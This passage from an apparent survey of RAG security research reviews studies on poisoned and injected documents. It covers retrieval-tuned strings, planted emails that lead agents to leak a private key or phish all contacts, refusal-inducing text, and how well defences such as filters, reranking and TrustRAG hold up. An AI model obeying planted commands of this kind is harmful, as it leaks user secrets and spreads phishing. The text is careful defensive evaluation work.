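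Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval. Llama-3-8B went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. To see whether unsafe documents caused the increase, An and colleagues had Llama Guard 2 and a second model check them. They counted a set of five documents as unsafe if both models flagged at least one document in it, and only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table shows how often some of the eleven models gave unsafe answers without retrieval and when told to use only the retrieved documents.

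| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents make unsafe answers much more likely, but they are rare. Llama-3-8B gives unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe documents and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones. Since only 5.3% of documents are unsafe, the overall rate is 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%, or about 9.2%, and safe documents account for 81.8% of the unsafe answers. Testing the model and the documents separately could lead an evaluator to underestimate this rate, putting it at 5.6% or less, by assuming that an unsafe answer requires either an unsafe document (5.3%) or a question on which the model fails anyway (0.3%).

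An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning an explanation of how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting that denial. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, despite instructions in the prompt to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources, but they didn't test this explanation.

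Gemma-7B may look like an exception only because it is bad at using documents. It answered only 42.5% of harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2%, even though the retrieved text contained the answers.

The experiment was limited to one retriever, one corpus, and models from 2023 and 2024. Automated judges labelled both answers and documents, although the researchers checked a sample of the documents by hand. The safe and unsafe document sets also belong to different questions, and many of the unsafe ones are about malware, so the difference between the last two columns of the table isn't due only to the documents.

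*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a follow-up with more control over the documents, supports the finding only in part. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions, using documents the researchers chose. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when one document contained the harmful information. When the documents were on the topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi-4's rate rose slightly, and only Qwen-2.5-7B's rose clearly. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe with these on-topic ones. Random harmless documents led to the safest behaviour, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the effect. The danger from safe documents thus seems to depend heavily on the model, and an operator can't infer it from a test without retrieval.

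Testing stages separately can also make a system look more vulnerable than it is. An and colleagues optimised jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model break its rules, against Llama-3-8B without retrieval. Most of them failed once the system added documents. Optimising the prompts with a fixed set of documents worked better, but they succeeded less often in the full system because changing the prompt made the retriever fetch different documents.

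### What stage-level tests are good for

Tests of a single stage take little compute. A developer can run a filter on a few thousand labelled passages without calling a generator and repeat the test after every change.

Tests of single stages also help to locate faults. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, argue that an end-to-end test of a web-browsing agent can't show why it gave a harmful answer, because a single run determines the search query, the page, its content and the time of fetching together. They fixed the page and varied the rest across eight models. Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised compliance by 25% on average compared with no retrieval. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, answers averaged 2.66 when the agent fetched the page as part of the harmful request, and 2.44 when it fetched the page before receiving the request. The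 difference is modest, but it identifies a step that a developer could change, which the overall harm score could not.

A test of a single stage can put an upper limit on the success rate of the whole attack. In the invented example with 100 questions, the malicious passage reached the prompt for 45 of them, so the ASR can't exceed 45% with any generator. This limit holds only if the attack needs that passage to succeed. Some failures happen without a malicious passage, as the unsafe answers from safe documents show.

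If the tester has measured every conditional rate on the same cases, multiplying the rates gives the attack success rate (ASR). The result may not predict the ASR after a change to the system, though. Suppose the operator installs a stricter filter that keeps 30 malicious passages instead of 60. If the later rates stayed the same, successful attacks would fall from 27 to 13 or 14. But 33 of the original 60 passages failed at a later stage anyway. If the new filter removed only passages from that group, all 27 attacks would still succeed. An operator who has recorded how far each attack got can check which group the removed passages came from.

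## Do malicious instructions in documents get through a complete pipeline?

Two studies that ran attacks through to the final answer or action reached different conclusions. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) found that most attacks settled at a success rate of around 40%. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the retriever selected the planted text almost every time, and that one malicious email could get a team of AI agents to leak a private login key in 80% of runs. Much of the difference comes from the goal of the planted text and the capabilities of the system.

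### False answers in a typical application

De Stefano and colleagues wanted to test the kind of system that developers build. They searched Medium and Reddit for recommended RAG frameworks, took the three that came up most often (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack), and read the introductory documentation for each. They based a prototype on this documentation. It covers the whole pipeline, from downloading documents to generating an answer, with reranking as an optional step.

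They varied ten settings of this prototype: chunk size, chunk overlap, the retriever used for indexing, the retriever used for search, the number of chunks retrieved (k), the reranker, the generator, how the generator processes the chunks, and two controls on the randomness of its output. By default, the system gave six chunks of up to 1,000 characters to Llama-3-8B and didn't rerank them.

The test set had 119 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, the corpus contained one Wikipedia page with the correct answer and one document, written by GPT-4, with a false answer. The researchers added 3,000 unrelated documents. They also reworded the questions, partly because the models had probably seen the originals in training. They assumed the attacker knew roughly what users would ask, but not the exact wording or the system's settings.

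The planted documents in the paper's attacks state false answers and contain no commands, so the attacks are, strictly speaking, knowledge poisoning, although the paper describes them as indirect prompt injection.

De Stefano and colleagues sorted the responses into four classes by searching them for known variants of the correct and false answers. A response was benign if it contained only the correct answer, malicious if it contained only the false one, ambiguous if it contained both, and inconclusive if it contained neither. The table shows the results for the default settings. In the last four rows, the attacker added text next to the false answer to improve its ranking.

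| Planted document | Benign | Malicious | Ambiguous | Inconclusive | Malicious chunks among the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| False answer only | 43% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 1.9 |
| With words tuned to the question (ASC, aggressive version) | 50% | 18% | 15% | 17% | 2.0 |
| With tuned but more fluent words (PAT) | 42% | 24% | 18% | 16% | 2.1 |
| With a linking sentence from a language model (IDEM) | 35% | 37% | 16% | 12% | 2.5 |
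| With the question repeated (Query+) | 39% | 39% | 19% | 3% | 2.6 |

The 40% figure fits only the last two rows. ASC was no better than a plain false document. The paper also reports a rate of up to 60% if ambiguous responses count as successes, and for Query+ the successes and ambiguous responses do add up to 58%. Whether ambiguous responses should count depends on the use, because a reader who sees two answers may check them, but a program that acts on the response can't be relied on to do so.

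The researchers found eleven papers on making documents rank higher, but only three came with usable code. Those methods target only the ranking, which may explain why they had so little effect on the final answer. Chunking also made them less effective, which a test of the retriever on whole documents would have missed. When the added text was at the start of the document, the splitter could separate it from the false answer, and the average malicious rate fell from 27% to 18%, about the same as for a plain false document.

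### Settings and redundant documents

Changing one setting at a time rarely helped. One reranker made attacks succeed less often but halved accuracy when there was no attack. Answering from each chunk separately and then merging the answers cut normal accuracy to about 20%. Raising k did lower the malicious rate somewhat, as it did for PoisonedRAG.

De Stefano and colleagues then combined the settings that had looked best, including a stronger embedding model, twelve chunks instead of six, and GPT-4 as the generator. With Query+, the malicious rate fell only from 39% to 32%. They concluded that the settings were largely ineffective as a defence.

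This conclusion depends on leaving out the ambiguous responses. If they count as successes, the success rate fell from 58% to 36% for Query+ and from 53% to 37% for IDEM. This substantial improvement may be due mostly to GPT-4, since the team changed the generator along with everything else.

The combined configuration also gives the clearest evidence that the document that ranks best is not always the most successful. The most successful document, which a language model had rewritten to promote the false answer, succeeded on 43% of the questions with an average of 2.7 malicious chunks in the prompt. Query+ averaged 3.9 chunks but succeeded on 32%.

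More genuine documents lowered the attack's success rate. For 20 of the questions, the team added more pages from Google and more false documents. With six false documents in the corpus, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when there was one genuine document and about 45% when there were four. This effect is plausible, but on 20 questions the drop amounts to about three answers. An attacker can also add more documents, and two plain false documents worked about as well as one optimised document.

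### Getting a command retrieved

Chang and colleagues object that most tests of prompt injection skip the retriever. A typical test plants a command in an email and then has the user ask about the "latest email", so the command is certain to reach the model. When they planted a plain command in eleven standard retrieval corpora and used ordinary questions, the command never reached the top five results.

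Chang and colleagues handle getting retrieved and getting obeyed separately, by splitting the planted text into two parts. The first is a short string, found by automated search, whose only purpose is to bring the text close to the target question in the embedding space. The second contains the command. PoisonedRAG divides its passages in a similar way but uses the question itself as the first part.

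The attacker in this study knows the target question and can add one text to the corpus for it. The attacker can't see the corpus or any model's parameters, but can send text to the retriever's embedding model and see the embeddings. For commercial models, this costs between $0.21 and $0.76 per question.

The researchers tested 100 questions per corpus. The table, which uses figures from the full version of the paper, shows how often the planted text reached the top five with the default string length.

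| Corpus | Documents | Planted text in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 74% |
| FEVER | 5.4 million | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% |
| DBPedia | 4.6 million | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 99% |
| TREC-COVID | 171,000 | 88% |
| ArguAna | 87,000 | 78% |
| FiQA | 58,000 | 98% |
| SciFact | 52,000 | 100% |
| NFCorpus | 36,000 | 100% |
| SCIDOCS | 26,000 | 100% |

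The retrieval rate averages 94%. The paper's claim of near-100% retrieval is fair for eight of the corpora but overstates the rate for three. Longer strings typically raised the rate on MS MARCO and ArguAna above 80%.

The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, while the size of the corpus made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. This suggests that redundant documents, as well as giving the generator more correct evidence, can keep the planted text out of the prompt if they are close enough to the question.

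The paper's other main claim is that the attack works on eight embedding models. Chang and colleagues tested all eight only on FiQA, with rates of 90% to 100%, and compared corpora using a single model. The attacker also has to know, or guess well, which embedding model the system uses. When text was tuned to a different model, OpenAI's model ranked it in the top five for at most 30% of questions.

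Repeating the question was a much weaker way to get a command retrieved, working for about 20% of questions on ArguAna. But when the planted text was a false claim instead of a command, repeating the question got it into the top five results 97–100% of the time on three corpora. A false claim about OpenAI's CEO is on topic for a question about OpenAI's CEO, whereas a general command to ignore other sources isn't close to any particular question. Retrieval is therefore mainly an obstacle for attackers who plant commands.

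### Getting the command obeyed

In the simplest test of a complete pipeline, Chang and colleagues planted a command telling the model to answer "Yes" to every question. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 10% to 100% across combinations of twelve open models and eleven corpora, and the rounded figures in the paper average about 65%. Chang and colleagues conclude that nearly any model can be reliably hijacked once the text is in the top k, but an average of 65% is too low to support that claim. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable, and larger models were no safer.

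The tests with agents used one user's mailbox from the Enron corpus of real emails. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 generate ten common questions about the mailbox's contents, then planted one malicious email per question. This route is realistic because the EchoLeak attack on a Microsoft assistant also began with an email. In the first setup, a single agent could search the mailbox, list contacts, send emails and run code. In the second, several agents shared these jobs under a coordinating agent.

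The table gives the success rates for GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. For the first column, the researchers put the command directly into the model's context. The other two columns include retrieval, and the last one combines the question with the specially found string.

| Attacker's goal | Command already in context | Question repeated | Question and string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 4% | 14% | 16% |
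| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 77% | 38% | 84% |
| Copy the command into an outgoing email | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Leak a private key, one agent | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Leak a private key, several agents | 58% | 56% | 80% |

Retrieval made the clearest difference to phishing links. The agent rewrote the user's question before searching, so an email that repeated the original question reached the top five results only 56% of the time. Adding the string raised this to 100%.

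The best-known result is the 80% in the last row. The paper's abstract says "over 80%", but its table gives 80%, with a standard deviation of seven points. Better retrieval can't explain the gain over the 56% beside it, because the email that only repeated the question also reached the top five every time in this test. Chang and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to act on text that closely matches the question. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with 56% for the repeated question and 36% for the combined text. Ten questions and five runs are too few to tell whether the suggested explanation is right.

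For GPT-4o, moving from one agent to several raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 80%. The proposed explanation is that the agent that runs the code gets it from another agent it trusts, and doesn't receive the email or the user's request. This is plausible, but the researchers also adapted the command for the multi-agent setup, so the wording could account for some of the increase.

These results also suggest that a test that skips retrieval may not give the worst case. The key leaked in 58% of runs when the command was already in context, but in 80% with the complete system. The first test left out the extra words that got the email retrieved, and those words may have changed how the agents treated the email.

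### Three defences at the retrieval stage

The first defence rewords the user's question before the search to stop it matching the text the attacker prepared. This lowered the retrieval rate of the planted text by less than ten percentage points on most corpora, although on TREC-COVID the rate fell to about 44%. An attacker who prepared for several wordings recovered the loss. On MS MARCO, this attacker reached 79%, compared with 70% for the original attack without any defence.

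The second is a perplexity filter. On FiQA, the planted texts had an average perplexity of 154, compared with 47 for genuine documents. A simple change to the planted text brought its perplexity down to 14 and left the command intact. Chang and colleagues therefore call perplexity filtering fundamentally flawed. Their evidence rules out a filter that removes only text with high perplexity. But 14 is unusually low, so a filter with both a lower and an upper limit might catch it, though they don't report testing one.

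The third defence hides randomly chosen words in each document. Hiding ten words left the retrieval rate at 100% on FiQA. Hiding exactly the words in the attacker's string lowered the rate noticeably, but a defender wouldn't know which words those are, since many are ordinary words like "business".

All three results measure whether the planted text was retrieved, so they don't show how often the agents would still have carried out the command. The study also leaves out defences that scan the assembled context for commands, and models trained to ignore such commands.

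### Why the findings differ

One of the smaller experiments by Chang and colleagues can be compared fairly directly with Rag 'n Roll. They followed the PoisonedRAG setup, planting one false claim per question in Natural Questions and using Llama-2-7B as the generator. Their own string and the repeated question each had an ASR of up to 58%. PoisonedRAG's measure counts any answer that contains the false one, so the comparable Rag 'n Roll figure is the one that includes ambiguous responses, which is also 58% for Query+. The exact match is a coincidence, given the different models and corpora, but the two studies found similar rates at which one false document changes an answer.

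Retrieval was also not much of an obstacle in Rag 'n Roll. Its corpus had only about 3,200 documents, with one genuine page per question, and a plain false document already supplied about two of the six chunks, so better ranking could add little. By contrast, commands planted in a large corpus as plain text were never retrieved, so those attacks worked only after the retrieval problem was solved, and then only sometimes.

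The generator's behaviour then depended on the task. GPT-4o almost never ran the attacker's code when it worked alone, and it gave the fixed answer in at most 16% of runs. It sent emails much more often, which is a normal part of an assistant's work. An attacker can't send emails through a system that can only answer questions.

The success criteria differ for the same reason. A response can contain both the wrong answer and the correct one, which Rag 'n Roll puts in a separate class, whereas an email is either sent or not. Genuine documents can counter a false claim by supporting a different answer, but they probably do less against a command to contact everyone in the address book. Neither study tested this directly.

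### Rerankers, ingestion and newer models

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their attack against rerankers, or against retrievers that combine embeddings with keyword search. In experiments on product recommendations by Yin and colleagues, about a fifth of the edited descriptions dropped out at retrieval. Their results also suggest that a reranker could help either the attacker or the defender. In tests with a fixed set of ten candidates, adding a reranker raised the average success rate by 16.5%, because it moved the attacked products up the list. Passing only the top five to the generator then lowered the rate by 4.6%. The reranker was a language model, so it may also follow planted commands. The team chose that model, Qwen3-8B, partly because it is easy to attack, so other rerankers may be more resistant.

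The type of attack mattered even more. In the complete pipeline, attacks that used the model's parameters to tune individual words succeeded less than 2% of the time. Persuasive text refined by a language model mostly got through retrieval and remained effective.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, use reranking as a defence. They rank text by its relevance to the question instead of trying to detect attacks, and report that, of the defences they tested, only theirs stayed usable against a fully adaptive attacker. This is promising for question answering, but Chang and colleagues' attack produces text written to look relevant, so testing the defence against that attack would be informative.

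Like the PoisonedRAG study, both end-to-end studies start with the planted document already in the corpus. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) provides a benchmark that starts earlier, following social media content from ingestion to the final answer. It includes defences that strip hidden markup and unusual characters.

There appear to be no independent replications of Rag 'n Roll or the attack by Chang and colleagues, and no published results for either on a model released in 2026. The 80% figure covers only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in one mailbox with ten questions.

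## How do poisoning attacks and defences fare across different pipeline designs?

Researchers usually demonstrate attacks on systems that retrieve passages once and then answer, but developers also build pipelines that search several times, hold conversations, or search only when a first answer looks uncertain. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares these designs using RAG Security Bench, which covers 13 attacks and seven defences. Some of the team also built RAGForensics.

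Seven of the 13 attacks aim to make the system give a particular false answer. Three are denial-of-service attacks, which aim to make it refuse a particular question, and the other three aim to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. Unless stated otherwise, the system retrieves five passages and GPT-4o-mini writes the answer. The researchers used 100 target questions for each type of attack and averaged the results over five runs.

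### Adding correct passages to the corpus

The benchmark uses five question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ. In the standard version of Natural Questions, the system usually finds only one passage that supports the correct answer, so planted text has little competition. The benchmark therefore also includes two expanded versions of each dataset. For these, GPT-4o-mini wrote extra passages supporting the correct answer, five per target question in the medium version and 30 in the large one.

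The table averages the attack success rate (ASR) over the five datasets for some of the attacks.

| Attack | Planted text | Standard | 5 extra passages | 30 extra passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | False claim | 76% | 23% | 6% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | Command to give the false answer | 95% | 21% | 7% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Factual-sounding text that mentions both answers | 94% | 55% | 25% |
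| JamInject | Command to refuse | 87% | under 1% | under 1% |
| JamOracle | Text written to provoke a refusal | 83% | 6% | 3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that enriching a corpus with relevant content is a simple and effective layer of defence. The drop is large, but this conclusion is too strong because they built the expanded sets by putting the target question at the start of every extra passage, the same trick black-box PoisonedRAG uses to get its passages retrieved. An operator could do this only by knowing in advance which questions an attacker would target.

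As a rough estimate, if five planted and five genuine passages all start with the question and compete equally, the planted ones should take half of the retrieved places. With 30 genuine passages, they should take 5/35, or 14%. The measured poison fractions for black-box PoisonedRAG average 50% and 20%, respectively. The benchmark reports an F1-score, which equals the poison fraction when the system retrieves as many passages as the attacker planted. Most of the drop in retrieval of planted passages is therefore about what one would expect when genuine passages also start with the question.

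Redundancy that arises naturally may help less, since adding ordinary web pages in Rag 'n Roll lowered the ASR only modestly.

The expanded sets are still useful for comparing attacks. With five extra passages on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG filled 48% of the retrieved places but succeeded on 11% of the questions. CorruptRAG-AK, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filled 40% and succeeded on 50%. These results support that paper's criticism of PoisonedRAG.

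PoisonedRAG also had a lower attack success rate on the standard Natural Questions dataset than in its original study, at 62% instead of 97%. One cause is the model that writes the false passages. GPT-4o-mini often failed to write a convincing one, and the rate rose to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote them instead.

### Retrievers, similarity scores and models

Some ordinary settings changed the results as much as a defence would. Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, never succeeded on Natural Questions when the retriever ranked passages by cosine similarity, but succeeded 97% of the time when the retriever used the dot product, which also depends on the length of the embedding vectors. Zhang and colleagues think the dot product gives an attacker more room to optimise a passage.

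The choice of retriever mattered most when the corpus contained competing correct passages. On the medium version of Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AS, a simpler variant of CorruptRAG-AK, succeeded on 13% to 15% of questions with two retrievers and on 66% with the third. Operators therefore can't assume that redundant correct passages will still protect a system if they change the retriever.

Retrieving more passages did little to defend against poisoning on the standard Natural Questions dataset. Most attacks remained highly effective with up to 30 passages in the prompt, because the additional passages rarely contained the correct answer. This qualifies the earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that retrieving more passages weakens PoisonedRAG.

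All ten generators in the benchmark were vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted planted commands best, but it still followed the black-box ones on 65% of questions, compared with 83% to 94% for the other nine.

### Branching, conditional and looping designs

Zhang and colleagues next tested six published alternatives to the ordinary pipeline, without adding any defence. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the standard Natural Questions dataset.

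| Design | How it works | False claim | Command to give a false answer | Command to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Retrieves once, then answers | 62% | 94% | 85% |
| AAR (sequential) | Same steps, with a retriever adapted to language models | 66% | 100% | 87% |
| SuRe (branching) | Drafts several answers, summarises the evidence for each and picks one | 48% | 67% | 47% |
| Adaptive-RAG (conditional) | A classifier decides whether the question needs retrieval | 55% | 94% | 85% |
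| IRCoT (loop) | Searches again until the response contains an answer | 60% | 94% | 85% |
| RQRAG (loop) | Splits the question into smaller ones | 70% | 71% | 2% |
| FLARE (loop) | Answers first, and retrieves only if the model gives that answer a low probability | 11% | 4% | 2% |

Adaptive retrieval, which Zhang and colleagues recommend as a promising direction for defence, protects a system only on questions for which it retrieves no documents. FLARE and Adaptive-RAG both decide when to retrieve. FLARE resisted every attack, but Adaptive-RAG was about as vulnerable as the ordinary pipeline, presumably because its classifier sent nearly all of these questions to the retriever.

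Skipping retrieval can make answers less accurate. In the large version of Natural Questions, which had 30 extra correct passages per question, FLARE answered 77% of questions correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack, compared with 89% for the ordinary pipeline. FLARE often didn't search for those passages, so it didn't benefit from them. The loss would probably be greater for a company's internal files or recent news, which the model can't have learned in training. If the model is confident in an outdated answer, FLARE will give that answer without checking it.

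RQRAG almost never refused to answer when planted text instructed it to, but its low attack success rate (ASR) overstates its safety. It answered only 59% of those questions correctly, so on about two in five it neither refused nor gave the right answer. A refusal attack can therefore do harm that ASR doesn't measure, because ASR counts only refusals.

### Conversations, images and agents

For the multi-turn test, a language model turned each target question into a five-turn conversation whose last question depended on the earlier turns, for instance by using "it" instead of a name. The system rewrote that last question to make sense on its own before searching. With GPT-4o-mini, the ASR of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 44%, and that of the planted command fell from 94% to 17%.

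Retrieval explains only part of the second drop, because the commands still made up about half of the retrieved results. A command tied to the exact wording of a question may become less effective when the user rephrases it. The attacker in this test hadn't prepared for rewording, so the results don't show how well the attack would work in a conversation if they had.

This test counts refusals as attack successes, which makes its attack success rates (ASRs) hard to interpret. The system retrieved no planted passages for any of the three trigger attacks, yet their reported ASRs are 20% to 30% with GPT-4o-mini, and Phantom's is 73% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models must have refused for some other reason, so part of the 47% reported for JamInject with GPT-4o-mini is probably ordinary refusal too.

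In the multimodal test, the corpus contained 481,782 pairs of images and texts, and users asked questions about an image. An attack designed for multimodal systems succeeded on 68% to 96% of 50 questions, depending on the model. The test allowed the attacker to plant the same image the user would submit, which makes retrieval easy. This assumption is realistic for a well-known picture but not for a photo the user has just taken.

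The agent test used a memory of 10,000 worked examples that an agent consults when answering questions that require several steps of reasoning. The adapted version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 25% to 67% of questions across seven models, and CorruptRAG-AK on 51% to 94%. The researchers stored each planted entry under the embedding of the target question, so retrieval was again nearly certain. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent's added complexity doesn't hinder attacks. Their results support this only for the steps after retrieval in agents that answer questions. Chang and colleagues tested agents that could send emails or run code and found that attack success varied greatly with the action.

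### What the defences cost

Four of the seven defences change how the system processes the question and passages. Paraphrasing rewords the question before the search. InstructRAG asks the model to explain how the passages support its answer and to rely on its own knowledge if they don't help. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and merge that with the passages, and RobustRAG answers from each passage separately. Two other defences are filters, one based on perplexity and one on the length of the embedding vector (its norm). The seventh, TrustRAG, combines a filter with a prompt that lets the model use its own knowledge.

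The next table gives the ASR on the standard Natural Questions with one defence applied at a time. The last column is the accuracy on the questions used to test Phantom. The undefended system retrieved none of Phantom's passages, so this column approximates accuracy without an attack.

| Defence | False claim | Command to give a false answer | Command to refuse | Accuracy with Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
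| None | 62% | 94% | 85% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 93% | 88% | 69% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 7% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 8% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 53% | 84% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 85% | 96% |
| Norm filter | 61% | 94% | 85% | 96% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 1% | 82% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG work well against attacks that try to make the model refuse to answer, and they reduce accuracy only slightly, but they do little against planted false claims. A model that can already answer the question can ignore a passage telling it to refuse, whereas a plausible false claim can lead it to change its answer. Paraphrasing appears to reduce accuracy the most, mostly through refusals, though some of these may come from planted passages that the reworded question retrieved. On the large version of Natural Questions, paraphrasing reduced accuracy by only two percentage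 points.

RobustRAG halved the attack success rate (ASR) for false claims even though 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. Its guarantee assumes that only a minority are malicious. However, it also increased refusals when attacks were otherwise failing. On the large version of Natural Questions, the ASR of JamInject, which tries to make the system refuse to answer, was 2% without a defence and 13% with RobustRAG.

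The two filters let almost everything through. For PoisonedRAG passages, both had a miss rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of texts in the corpus, which makes it difficult to set a threshold. Some of their detection scores for the perplexity filter are inconsistent, so the attack success rates (ASRs) are a safer guide. For CorruptRAG-AK on Natural Questions, for example, they report no misses and no false positives but an overall detection accuracy of 14%.

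TrustRAG's results in the table are much better than the rest, but they overstate how well it uses the documents. On the standard Natural Questions, it removed essentially all of the PoisonedRAG passages, which had filled 96% of the top five, so the model had almost nothing left to read. Most of TrustRAG's 68% accuracy under that attack must therefore have come from the model's own knowledge.

On the expanded datasets, TrustRAG removed nearly all the harmless passages as well. Its filter groups similar passages and treats some groups as suspicious, and the extra passages probably looked like an attack because they all started with the same question. On the large version of Natural Questions, TrustRAG lowered accuracy from 89% to 73% without reducing PoisonedRAG's ASR, which was 3% with or without the defence.

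The problem also occurs with real passages. In the Phantom tests on the five standard datasets, TrustRAG removed 26–50% of harmless passages. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 59% with TrustRAG and 97% without a defence. FLARE, the most resistant design in the benchmark, and TrustRAG, the most effective defence, both protect answers partly by not using the corpus.

### SafeRAG and the point of injection

Most tests in RAG Security Bench start with text planted in the corpus. In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) instead inserted text at three points: the corpus, the retrieved passages, and the passages left after filtering. They built 100 questions from Chinese news articles and wrote much of the attack text by hand.

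The benchmark has four attacks. "Silver noise" fills the context with passages that each contain part of the answer, crowding out the rest. Conflict passages are genuine passages with facts changed. "Soft ads" are promotions hidden in otherwise useful passages, and Liang and colleagues classify them as a form of toxicity. The denial-of-service attack is a fake safety warning that the other evidence is unreliable.

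Liang and colleagues compared four retrievers, two filters and eight generators, changing one kind of component at a time and leaving the others at their defaults. Attacks worked best when the attack text entered the pipeline after the filter, less well when it entered after retrieval, and least well when it was placed in the corpus. This is expected, since text inserted later has fewer stages to get through. Noise placed in the corpus was retrieved about half the time.

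Which component was safest depended on the attack. A retriever that combined keyword search, embeddings and reranking resisted noise best but was more vulnerable to conflicting facts. A filter that compressed passages made noise and conflict attacks more damaging because it discarded details needed for the answer, but it helped against ads and fake warnings by removing them. The other filter, which checked whether passages supported an answer, had almost no effect on ads or fake warnings. Someone who tested only one attack could choose a filter that weakens the system against another.

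For retrieval, the benchmark uses a combined score:

RA = (recall of genuine passages + 1 − recall of attack passages) / 2

A retriever scores 0.5 whether it returns nothing or everything, so the score is hard to interpret without its two parts. Liang and colleagues also measured whether the attack's key terms appeared in the answers and whether a reader could identify the correct facts from them. Their automated judgements of attack success agreed with human judgements in at least 95% of cases.

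The default tests fixed the share of attack passages at three of six for noise and one of two for the other attacks. A conflicting passage therefore appeared in the prompt with only one genuine passage. A system that reads ten passages might behave quite differently.

### A recent attack against five filters

Defences that worked against older attacks may fail against newer ones. *InceptionRAG* tests its attack, which needs to control only two of the ten retrieved passages, against five filters. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for this attack and for PoisonedRAG in the same setting, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator.

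| Filter | InceptionRAG, Natural Questions | InceptionRAG, HotpotQA | InceptionRAG, MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 90% | 83% | 32% |
| AVFilter | 72% | 75% | 60% | 17% |
| FilterRAG | 41% | 15% | 57% | 3% |
| MIS, from ReliabilityRAG | 57% | 79% | 76% | 20% |
| RAGForensics | 48% | 51% | 54% | 9% |
| RAGDefender | 29% | 24% | 42% | 1% |

Every filter reduced the attack success rate, but none made the attack rare on all three datasets. FilterRAG came closest on HotpotQA but did much worse on MS-MARCO. RAGForensics did much worse than in its developers' own tests, where it started from a user's report of a wrong answer. *InceptionRAG* uses it for the harder task of filtering before the model answers.

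The comparison with PoisonedRAG somewhat favours the newer attack, which can send up to 25 queries per target question and adjust its text to the responses, whereas PoisonedRAG's black-box passages are fixed in advance. A service that limits or monitors repeated queries might reduce this advantage. The main comparison also omits accuracy, so it doesn't show whether RAGDefender's lower rates come with a loss of accuracy like TrustRAG's.

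More capable models were generally more vulnerable. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 46% of questions with Llama-2-7B and 88% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper proposes a majority-voting defence much like RobustRAG. It lowered the attack success rate, but when there was no attack, it markedly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several passages.

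### One change at a time

These benchmarks show that poisoning can affect the final answer in many kinds of RAG system, and that retrieval settings and pipeline design can greatly change the attack success rate. They provide much less evidence about how designs and defences work together. RAG Security Bench runs its six alternative designs and its multi-turn, multimodal and agent systems without defences, and tests defences only on the ordinary pipeline. SafeRAG changes one component of a default pipeline at a time, and *InceptionRAG* tests its five filters individually.

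The untested combinations could matter. The norm filter, for example, looks for unusually long embedding vectors. The benchmark's default system uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so an attacker has little reason to produce long vectors and the filter had little to detect. The filter might do better with the dot product, under which Phantom became dangerous, but Zhang and colleagues tested the dot product only without defences.

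The OpenRAG-Soc benchmark, from Guo and Wei's *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tests both injection and poisoning in web and social media content, starting at ingestion. Another benchmark, PoisonArena, has several attackers compete instead of assuming only one. Their false answers may displace each other in the retrieved results, so an attack success rate measured with one attacker may not hold for any of them.

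The benchmark does not test InstructRAG in a multi-turn assistant, so their combined effect on planted commands can only be estimated. Multi-turn conversation alone reduced the ASR from 94% to 17%, and InstructRAG alone reduced it from 94% to 41%. If both reductions applied in full and independently, the combined ASR would be about 7%, but it would stay close to 17% if both stop the same attacks, which they may.

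## Do defences at several stages add up to protection?

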